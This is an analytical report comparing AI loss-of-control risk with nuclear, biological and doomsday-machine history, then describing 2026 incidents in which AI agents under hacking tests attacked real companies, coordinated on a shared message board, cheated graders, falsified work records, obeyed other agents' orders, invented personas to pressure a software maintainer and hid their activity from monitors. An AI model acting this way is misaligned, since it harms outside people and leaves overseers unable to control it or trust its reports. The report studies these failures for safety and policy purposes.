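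### A Compton constant for AI

The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies make a similar calculation by estimating a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark said he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will to adopt safety rules together.

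Tegmark's group had weaker AI models try to oversee stronger ones in four games, including one in which the overseer had to spot a back door in computer code. The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher than its overseer. A chess player with that advantage would expect to score about ten points out of eleven. The estimated success rates ranged from 9.4% in a war game to 51.7% in a debate, where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

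These results are discouraging, but they are not a probability of losing control. The stronger models deceived their overseers because the researchers had told them to, so the experiment measures how often people might fail to catch a system that is trying to get past them. It provides little evidence of how likely a system is to try, which is also needed to calculate a real Compton constant.

Konopinski and his colleagues could assume the worst about every uncertain quantity and still reach a reassuring answer. If people do the same for superintelligence, assuming that it wants power, hides this and outwits every overseer, they get a risk of 100%. Without a theory that rules out some of these assumptions, experts have to rely on judgment. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years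 at over 10%, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun has called such risks negligible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, which was also inspired by Compton, surveys the opinions of national security professionals.

Asking companies to publish their estimates is still worthwhile, because they would have to state assumptions that other people could check. But a company could choose the assumptions that let it continue. The physicists at Los Alamos also had reasons to want their bomb to be safe, but outsiders could later repeat their work because nitrogen behaves the same way no matter who studies it.

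### Kahn's Doomsday Machine and the Soviet Perimeter

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn imagined a computer connected to hundreds of sensors and to a device that could kill everyone on Earth. If the Soviet Union exploded, say, five nuclear bombs over the United States, the computer would set off the device, so no Soviet leader who believed the machine would work would attack.

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. He thought his hypothetical Doomsday Machine might meet every requirement except the last. If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people too automatically, and nobody could intervene. He therefore rejected it, even assuming it would deter an attack better than any other weapon. He found that almost everyone agreed, except some scientists and engineers who had focused too much on making deterrence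 effective.

The Doomsday Machine does exactly what its builders told it to do, so it is not misaligned. It is dangerous because they cannot reverse their decision. Kahn's reasoning still applies to AI, because he judged the machine both by how rarely it might fail and by what would happen if it did. A government that asks only how much superintelligence would strengthen its position makes the same mistake as Kahn's engineers.

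The Soviet Union later built a system, Perimeter, that partly resembled the machine. According to former Soviet officers, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. It would then check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for contact with the high command. If it detected explosions and contact was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but left the launch decision to the officers.

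Perimeter went on duty in 1985, but the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could not frighten an enemy in the way Kahn had described. Its defenders said it would let Soviet leaders wait when a warning was ambiguous, because they would know retaliation was certain even if they died. That is a real safety benefit, though it depended on the sensors and the officers working properly. Rendall and colleagues treat the system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think the idea might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

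The Soviets' fear of their own machine therefore affected what they built, but did not stop them from building it. They built it because an American first strike might have killed the leadership before it could order a response, and planners did not think ordinary command arrangements were enough to solve that problem. The Americans had submarines and airborne command posts, so they could more easily do without a Doomsday Machine.

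### The renunciation of germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He said such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. His order the same day, National Security Decision Memorandum 35, limited the American programme to defence but still allowed research into offensive methods where necessary to work out what defences the country needed.

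The US government cited the uncontrollability of germ weapons as a reason for giving them up, but it had other reasons too. Officials doubted that the weapons would be much use on a battlefield, since germs act slowly and depend on the weather. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that germ weapons could give small countries a cheap way to threaten large ones, which was a good reason for a superpower to discourage them.

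The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want to give up the option of biological weapons entirely, and American field tests in the 1960s had suggested that such weapons could work over large areas. Their low military value was therefore partly a matter of opinion. But the secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, largely agreed that it was low, and the United States could act on that view without becoming noticeably weaker.

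The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people and had worked on smallpox, which spreads from person to person and could easily have spread back to Soviet cities. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992. Some former participants said they had believed the Americans were cheating too. The programme continued after the leak at Sverdlovsk, so Soviet leaders went on accepting a danger that Nixon had publicly described and that had already killed Soviet citizens.

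The Soviet violation did little harm to American security, because the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country that gave up superintelligence might have no such protection against a rival that cheated.

### A nuclear attack that starves the attacker

In 1983 American scientists including Carl Sagan and Owen Brian Toon warned that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for months or years, and harvests would fail far from any explosion.

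In their 2012 article "Self-assured destruction", Alan Robock and Toon argued that a large nuclear attack would be suicidal even if the victim never fired back, because the smoke would ruin the attacker's own agriculture. In the usual theory of mutual assured destruction, it is the victim's retaliation that destroys the attacker. Robock and Toon also warned that a war between India and Pakistan in which each side used fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs could cool the world enough to damage crops in uninvolved countries.

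If leaders had fully accepted this, large arsenals would have lost much of their purpose. Arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said research on nuclear winter had influenced him. But the end of the Cold War explains most of the reduction, and none of the major nuclear powers has disarmed. The United States and Russia still have enough weapons to cause the disaster that Robock and Toon describe.

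The science of nuclear winter was harder to settle than the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The effect depends on how much soot burning cities produce and how high it rises. A 2018 Los Alamos study found that a regional nuclear war would put much less soot into the upper atmosphere than Robock's group expected. An official who wanted to keep the weapons could therefore cite a more reassuring model.

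Governments also value nuclear weapons mainly for the threat they pose. A missile can deter an enemy for fifty years without leaving its silo, and it doesn't harm the climate unless someone launches it. Superintelligence, however, is useful only while it is running, which is also when it could escape, so a state would face the danger even if it never attacked anyone.

*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, presents nuclear winter as a better comparison for AI than nuclear war, because the expected harm is uncertain and complicated disruption of global systems rather than a single blow. The comparison fits the gradual loss of control. It also suggests that governments will find the danger easy to discount, since they had trouble acting on nuclear winter even with models of what would happen.

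### When danger to the owner leads to restraint

American leaders gave up germ weapons because they thought they were losing little and already had something better. Strategists could reject the Doomsday Machine for much the same reason, since missiles under human command provided most of the deterrence without the certainty of extinction. The danger to the owner mattered in both cases, but the desire for the weapon was also weak. States kept their nuclear arsenals despite the warning about nuclear winter because they valued them highly and saw nothing that could replace them.

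Physicists who had strong reasons to build the atomic bomb still took seriously the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere, and the calculation satisfied nearly everyone who understood it. If it had shown that the air would burn, it is hard to imagine Oppenheimer arguing that Germany might get a different result. The same physics would have applied to both sides, and neither could have gained anything by going first.

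AGI fails these tests badly. Many officials expect it to bring enormous military and economic power, so the desire to build it is strong. Nobody has a calculation of the danger that most experts accept. The powerful but limited tools that Anthony Aguirre proposes might replace AGI for some purposes, such as designing drugs or improving factories, but they would not satisfy a government that wants a decisive advantage over its rival.

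Better evidence that nobody could control such a system would make winning less attractive, but it would have to convince people who had already invested heavily in the belief that someone could.

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose research Hatz describes, think the major powers are unlikely to reach an agreement on AI like the Non-Proliferation Treaty until they share an understanding of what stability would mean. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a United States proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. A common fear of losing control of AI could give the major powers a shared understanding of stability, because they would all be vulnerable to the same thing.

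### How a successful gamble becomes a habit

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall uses the history of nuclear weapons to explain how a technology that could destroy its owners can become permanent before people agree that it is dangerous. When the weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity's existence. Leading scientists called for international control, but President Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely accepted, states had built their security around the weapons, which made them hard to give up. The political scientist Rabitz finds a similar problem with new technologies in general. Uncertainty prevents strong agreements at first, and established uses get in the way later.

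Rendall also explains why people keep accepting the risk. In *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of the article, he writes that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but make the eventual war far worse. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the risk to its successors. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that a nuclear war would probably kill them, yet few called it one of their country's biggest problems. It seemed distant, and they thought they could do nothing about it.

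Tegmark and his students give a formula for how quickly small risks add up. If each new AI system has a probability *p* of escaping human control for good, and the risks are independent, the chance that humans are still in control after *n* systems is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls below one half after 69 systems if each risk is 1%, and after seven if each is 10%. Until one escapes, each system that stays under control will look like evidence that the pessimists were wrong.

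Rendall doubts that superintelligence is a risk humanity has to survive only once, a view some people hold because an aligned system could help prevent later disasters. Alignment may be a long and messy process, more like curing all disease than curing polio, and a solution may not last. If he is right, governments could get used to AI as they got used to nuclear weapons. Giving up AI would probably be harder than giving up nuclear weapons, because many civilian businesses already depend on AI.

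### Starting alone

This history also supports a more hopeful reading. Nixon decided that the United States was better off without germ weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so he gave them up without waiting for a treaty or for proof that the Soviets would follow. The Biological Weapons Convention came less than three years later. When the United States eventually learned how badly the Soviets had cheated, it did not restart its own offensive programme. It also did not need an agreement with Moscow to do without a Doomsday Machine.

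Rendall and colleagues want the United States to pursue AI safety both on its own and in cooperation with others. A country can make its own systems less dangerous by testing them more carefully, refusing to let AI design its successors, or publishing what it learns about alignment. The United States could do any of this without giving up AI, just as it kept vaccines and defensive research after renouncing biological weapons in 1969. Hatz notes that historians of the bomb have found short periods, especially just after 1945, when proposals that would normally seem naive were taken seriously. If another such period came, a government that had already accepted limits on itself would be more credible.

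However, restraint by one country offers less protection against superintelligence than it did against anthrax. By closing its germ weapons programme, the United States ensured that no American factory would cause an outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet leak killed nobody in America. If China lost control of a superintelligence, the United States would be in danger no matter how careful it had been at home.

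## What the 2026 incidents show about AI as an obedient instrument

In 2026 several AI companies and a British government institute found that models under test had attacked real companies and people. The models were far weaker than a superintelligence, and people stopped them. But unlike a torpedo or a cloud of chlorine, they could understand instructions, so their behaviour is more direct evidence on whether a government could rely on advanced AI to obey.

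The best-documented cases all happened during hacking tests, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To find out what the model can do, testers switch off the safeguards that normally stop customers from using it for hacking. The models had been told to attack the practice targets, but they also attacked outsiders.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI told each agent to break a particular program through one particular flaw and warned that any other method would count as failure. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

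Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared server. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

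Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. The attack faded on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at once, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Meanwhile, other agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster.

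OpenAI blamed cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and the agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals. It found that training had reinforced increasingly complex cheating, which may have contributed. OpenAI had also left out safeguards it uses for customers. In later tests, the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

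The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. They relied heavily on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records, although about 5% of the agents involved were copies of it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic described three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it added a fourth in September. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the internet. Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits.

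Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted some records. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real, but in most of Anthropic's later replays it continued. In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

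In July Anthropic called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had seemed to believe that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now thought the models had been reckless and their reasoning had been biased towards carrying on. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

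### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the models internet access because a human attacker would have it, and it did not specifically tell them to leave outsiders alone. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

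In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm, though it wrote that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

According to the institute, the model was trying to finish its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to believe there was no solution within the rules. In others, it misbehaved even though it had everything it needed.

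Meta and Google have had incidents too. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### What happened when the model knew the target was real

In October UK AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it mistook a real person for a simulated one. The researchers restarted the model from just before it submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They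 then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. Its rate of attack did not fall, and it attacked in every sample even with all 16 additions.

A mistake about the target therefore does not explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, probably because it was set on completing its task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers found many invalid arguments like this, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

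A direct order worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 samples, or 12%. Few armies would accept a weapon that disobeyed orders to hold fire that often.

Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5.

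The researchers then tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios, to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
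| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but many more of their runs included remarks that they might be in an alignment test, compared with only 2% of runs for Mythos 5. The newer models may be better behaved, or just better at recognising a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. OpenAI's models, by contrast, attacked more with each release. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret, however, because 89% of its runs included a statement that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

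### Misconfiguration and repair

Someone who thinks of AI as a general-purpose technology can read these incidents as mistakes in running tests. Anthropic did not know that its test machines were online. OpenAI had software to monitor its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company calculated that the version of this software it was using by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The harm was tiny compared with NotPetya's, and the organisations have since tightened internet access and added monitoring. The incidents are also consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that the reliability of AI agents has lagged behind their accuracy.

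This account is mostly right about how to prevent a recurrence. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been sealed off as intended. But an open connection explains only how a model could reach outsiders, not why Mythos 5 went on attacking a person it could identify as real.

Some of the repairs also failed quickly. In early July, OpenAI replaced the server its agents had been misusing. This wiped their first message board, but they had built another by 8 July. The agents also escaped from an environment OpenAI had tested, through flaws nobody had known about. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitoring systems would not have flagged Mythos 5's malicious package, because the system accepted the model's false claim that nothing it touched was real.

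It is also unclear how much hacking tests reveal about ordinary work. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The British institute argues in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the problem matters beyond testing, because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised. Both may be right, since even rare overstepping can add up to many cases if enough people use a model.

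### A powerful tool, badly aimed

On the weapon view, the testers had armed a system, removed its safety catch and given it poor orders. The best example is Opus 4.7, which confused a real company with a fictional one of the same name, much as the Patriot's computer confused a British Tornado with a missile. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. A strategist might conclude that armed forces need to write clearer orders. The strategist might also want such a weapon, since a few hundred agents had got deep into a technology company's systems in days without anyone directing them.

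The replays of Mythos 5 fit this reading badly. If the model were a badly aimed weapon, better information about the target should have helped, but it did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked.

No one had aimed OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face either. They had clear instructions to use one flaw in one program, but spent days trying to get round those instructions. They also took orders from each other. One agent paused because it judged that an attack on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. In an army, this would be a serious failure of command, because the agent obeyed an order from a source that had no authority to give it.

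Other agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". OpenAI would have wanted them to refuse in this case, but a commander can't rely on a weapon whose copies reach different decisions about the same target. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in, although many had recognised that it was outside their task.

### Tasks pursued past the owner's limits

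The danger-to-builder view fits the OpenAI case best. The agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI server on 26 June, and their activity took it offline on 4 July, a week before they broke into Hugging Face. They also collected passwords and access useful for many purposes, as the power-seeking argument predicts. OpenAI found that some had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were gathering whatever might help the group. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that agreed to experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn how to cheat.

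This is the closest any of the incidents came to a goal independent of the assigned task. But the group was still mainly trying to fool the grader so that its members could pass, and some of the volunteers expected to fail anyway. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases, and UK AISI also attributed Mythos 5's conduct to its pursuit of the task. A system that will do almost anything to finish a job is dangerous, but these incidents provide no evidence of the long-term ambitions that Rendall and colleagues worry about.

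Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, but Mythos 5 disguised its activity from the public in the British test. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records outside investigators examined. These were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated grader rather than people. However, a method that deceives a grader could also deceive an investigator, and the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsifications.

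Other facts fit the view less well. The builder was not always the first to suffer, since Anthropic's models harmed outsiders and the agents in the British test did not attack the institute's own systems. The agents also did not behave much like a rival great power. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of OpenAI's remaining agents noticed that their passwords had stopped working and decided to wait.

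None of the incidents was a lasting loss of control. They do not meet the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and are closer to the mildest of Stix and colleagues' three degrees. UK AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the first alert. OpenAI took much longer. Its agents first gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May, and the company did not understand how serious the problem was until July.

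### An owner that stopped its own project

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Then another research model gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

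Aschenbrenner's 2024 complaint that laboratories would sacrifice little for safety fits OpenAI less well now. In September the company paused at what it called significant cost, without waiting for a treaty or for its competitors to stop. This is modest evidence that a developer will give up part of a lead for safety, though the pause lasted only eleven days and followed a second containment failure within three months.

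A pause also depends on the owner noticing a problem in time to stop the system. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion on the 16th, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until the 20th.

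## What national security officials say about losing control, and what governments have done

A government is a step further from an AI system than the company that runs it, so it would probably learn of an escape even later than OpenAI did. Many people with experience in American national security thought a loss of control was fairly likely even before they heard about the summer's incidents. The Trump administration has mostly tried to stay ahead of China and adopt AI faster, but in September 2026 the two governments also agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

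### What 111 practitioners expect

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology collected answers from 111 people who work on national security in the United States (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Of these, 87% serve or have served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents include former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors at the National Security Council, as well as academics and engineers who work closely with defence agencies.

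| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI reach human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains? | Median 2032 |
| When will AI significantly surpass people in all domains? | Median 2038, though 20 respondents said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half ran from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said 10% or more |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said 10% or more |
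| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most respondents said less than 1% |

Estimates varied widely around the median of 33%. About a quarter of respondents put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 15% or less, and another quarter put it at 75% or more. They also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Asked whether operators could detect and correct an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, 48% said it would depend entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible.

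Several respondents were thinking of a gradual loss of control. One worried about not knowing what people had handed over to AI, which backups it had "silently eliminated" and which human skills had weakened. Others pointed out that officials had no agreed procedure for acting on a warning sign, even if they recognised it.

The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to set one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's limit with that person's estimate of the risk and found that 61% put the risk at or above their limit.

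That figure has attracted attention, but it covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. It represents about 34 people, less than a third of the 111 in the sample. About nine of the 34 chose the same range for the risk and the limit, so some of them may have thought the risk slightly below what they would accept. The other 25 or so, 45% of the 56, clearly thought the risk too high. This is still striking for people who have spent their careers in government, but it does not show that most of the 111 think the risk is unacceptable.

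### Why misuse still ranks first

When respondents ranked the threats that AI poses to American national security, 72% put adversarial misuse, such as an enemy using AI to make biological or cyber weapons, among their top three. Only 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI. This ranking fits the weapon view, in which the main danger is what a rival will do with AI, but the odds respondents gave of losing control fit the danger-to-builder view.

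If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% of respondents both ranked misuse in their top three and put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more.

This is consistent, because the ranking depends on more than probability. "Operating outside human control" could describe a superintelligence that nobody can stop, or an agent that spends a weekend on another company's servers before somebody shuts it down. Suppose an official thinks there is a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control, and that one such case in twenty would kill more than 10 million people. She would put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control at about 1.7%. She could reasonably worry more about a terrorist attack using an AI-designed pathogen, which might be less likely than an escape but much deadlier.

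Practitioners also know how to respond to an enemy. Governments have agencies that track foreign hackers and weapons programmes, and those agencies can start work on AI-assisted hacking and weapons development immediately. No comparable agency has long experience with AI systems that resist their operators. Officials can rank a threat lower simply because no agency is responsible for it, but that would be a poor reason to prepare less for it.

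The 39% figure is also weak evidence of concern about misalignment, because people can cede agency to systems that do exactly what they are told. When asked separately about AI in the military, respondents most often worried that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could handle, and 62% put this in their top three concerns. The concern that a rival's AI would erode American technological superiority ranked lower. So when asked about their own side's weapons, respondents worried most about their own side losing control. The danger they had in mind is closer to Patriot crews having a minute to decide than to an AI having hidden goals.

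They agreed most strongly on the use of nuclear weapons, which 96% said must remain a human decision. Smaller majorities would prohibit autonomous military actions that could cause a war to escalate (70%), autonomous cyber operations (67%) and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation (56%). Limits like these appeal both to people who fear a misaligned system and to those who fear an ordinary software fault.

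Some respondents thought the national security community was framing AI wrongly. One objected that officials see AI as "a tool to acquire" when they should see it as an environment that changes deterrence and shortens the time for decisions. This is a useful correction to the weapon view, but deterrence and escalation concern what states do to one another, so an official could accept this correction and still never consider what the AI itself might do.

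### Who answered, and when

The institute invited 350 people, whom it found through professional networks and other participants' suggestions. People who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it, even with the institute offering $150. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Their estimates of the risk of losing control are therefore likely to be higher than those of national security officials in general. The ranking of misuse is probably less affected, since respondents put misuse first even though they were probably more worried than most officials about losing control.

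The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also sponsors a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. That is a reason to read the questions' wording carefully, though the Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Respondents also all saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour options near the top.

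The last survey answers came in on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that a lot had happened since the survey closed (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Respondents might well give higher estimates now, although some might be reassured that people stopped the agents.

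Tkeshelashvili also told the audience that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The survey does not support this, since half the respondents put the chance at 33% or less.

Even a perfect sample of this group would not show what the current administration believes, because many respondents have left government and those who remain do not necessarily set its AI policy. American policy could therefore differ from their views without any officials choosing to take a risk they themselves consider unacceptable.

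### Washington's policy of speed

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. In it, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Five months earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told an international summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

The plan says developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI difficult to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. It therefore recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. This goes further than the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission did in 2024. But the plan treats unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI, and does not suggest that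 the country might need to stop building more powerful systems until the research succeeds.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy as stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Out of context, "alignment" could refer to AI models or to agreement among the Pentagon's own offices. If it refers to models, the Pentagon has recognised misalignment and decided to accept some of it in order to move faster. A general might likewise accept imperfect aim in a new missile because he can correct it later. That reasoning works for a coding assistant that sometimes ignores instructions, but not for a system that could prevent anyone from correcting it.

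In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to get the most advanced models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster and to rewrite its decade-old policy on autonomous weapons. In August, after the summer's incidents, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

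Trump did not take up the idea of slowing down. When he met Xi Jinping at the White House in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Aschenbrenner would use part of the American lead to work on safety, whereas Trump treats preserving that lead as a reason to avoid new safety rules.

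### A hotline for AI incidents

At the same September summit, the two governments agreed to create a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House announcement *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the countries had already agreed in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety, and that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Even some supporters of discussing a common danger therefore justified it partly as a way to learn about a competitor.

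China's commerce ministry counts a conversation during trade talks in September as the first AI dialogue between China and the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it in New York, China's state broadcaster reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Both are economic officials, which may have made it easier to begin talking, but they do not command the armies or intelligence agencies that would have to respond to an escaped system.

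The American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is poor evidence that either government takes the danger-to-builder view. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, including systems already on sale, and not just for machines far more capable than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and China's calls the arrangement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

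The incident channel is better evidence. Before the summit, the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao reported in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) that China and the United States wanted a common understanding of major AI risks, including out-of-control AI agents. A government that saw AI purely as its own weapon would have less reason to set up a telephone line for such incidents.

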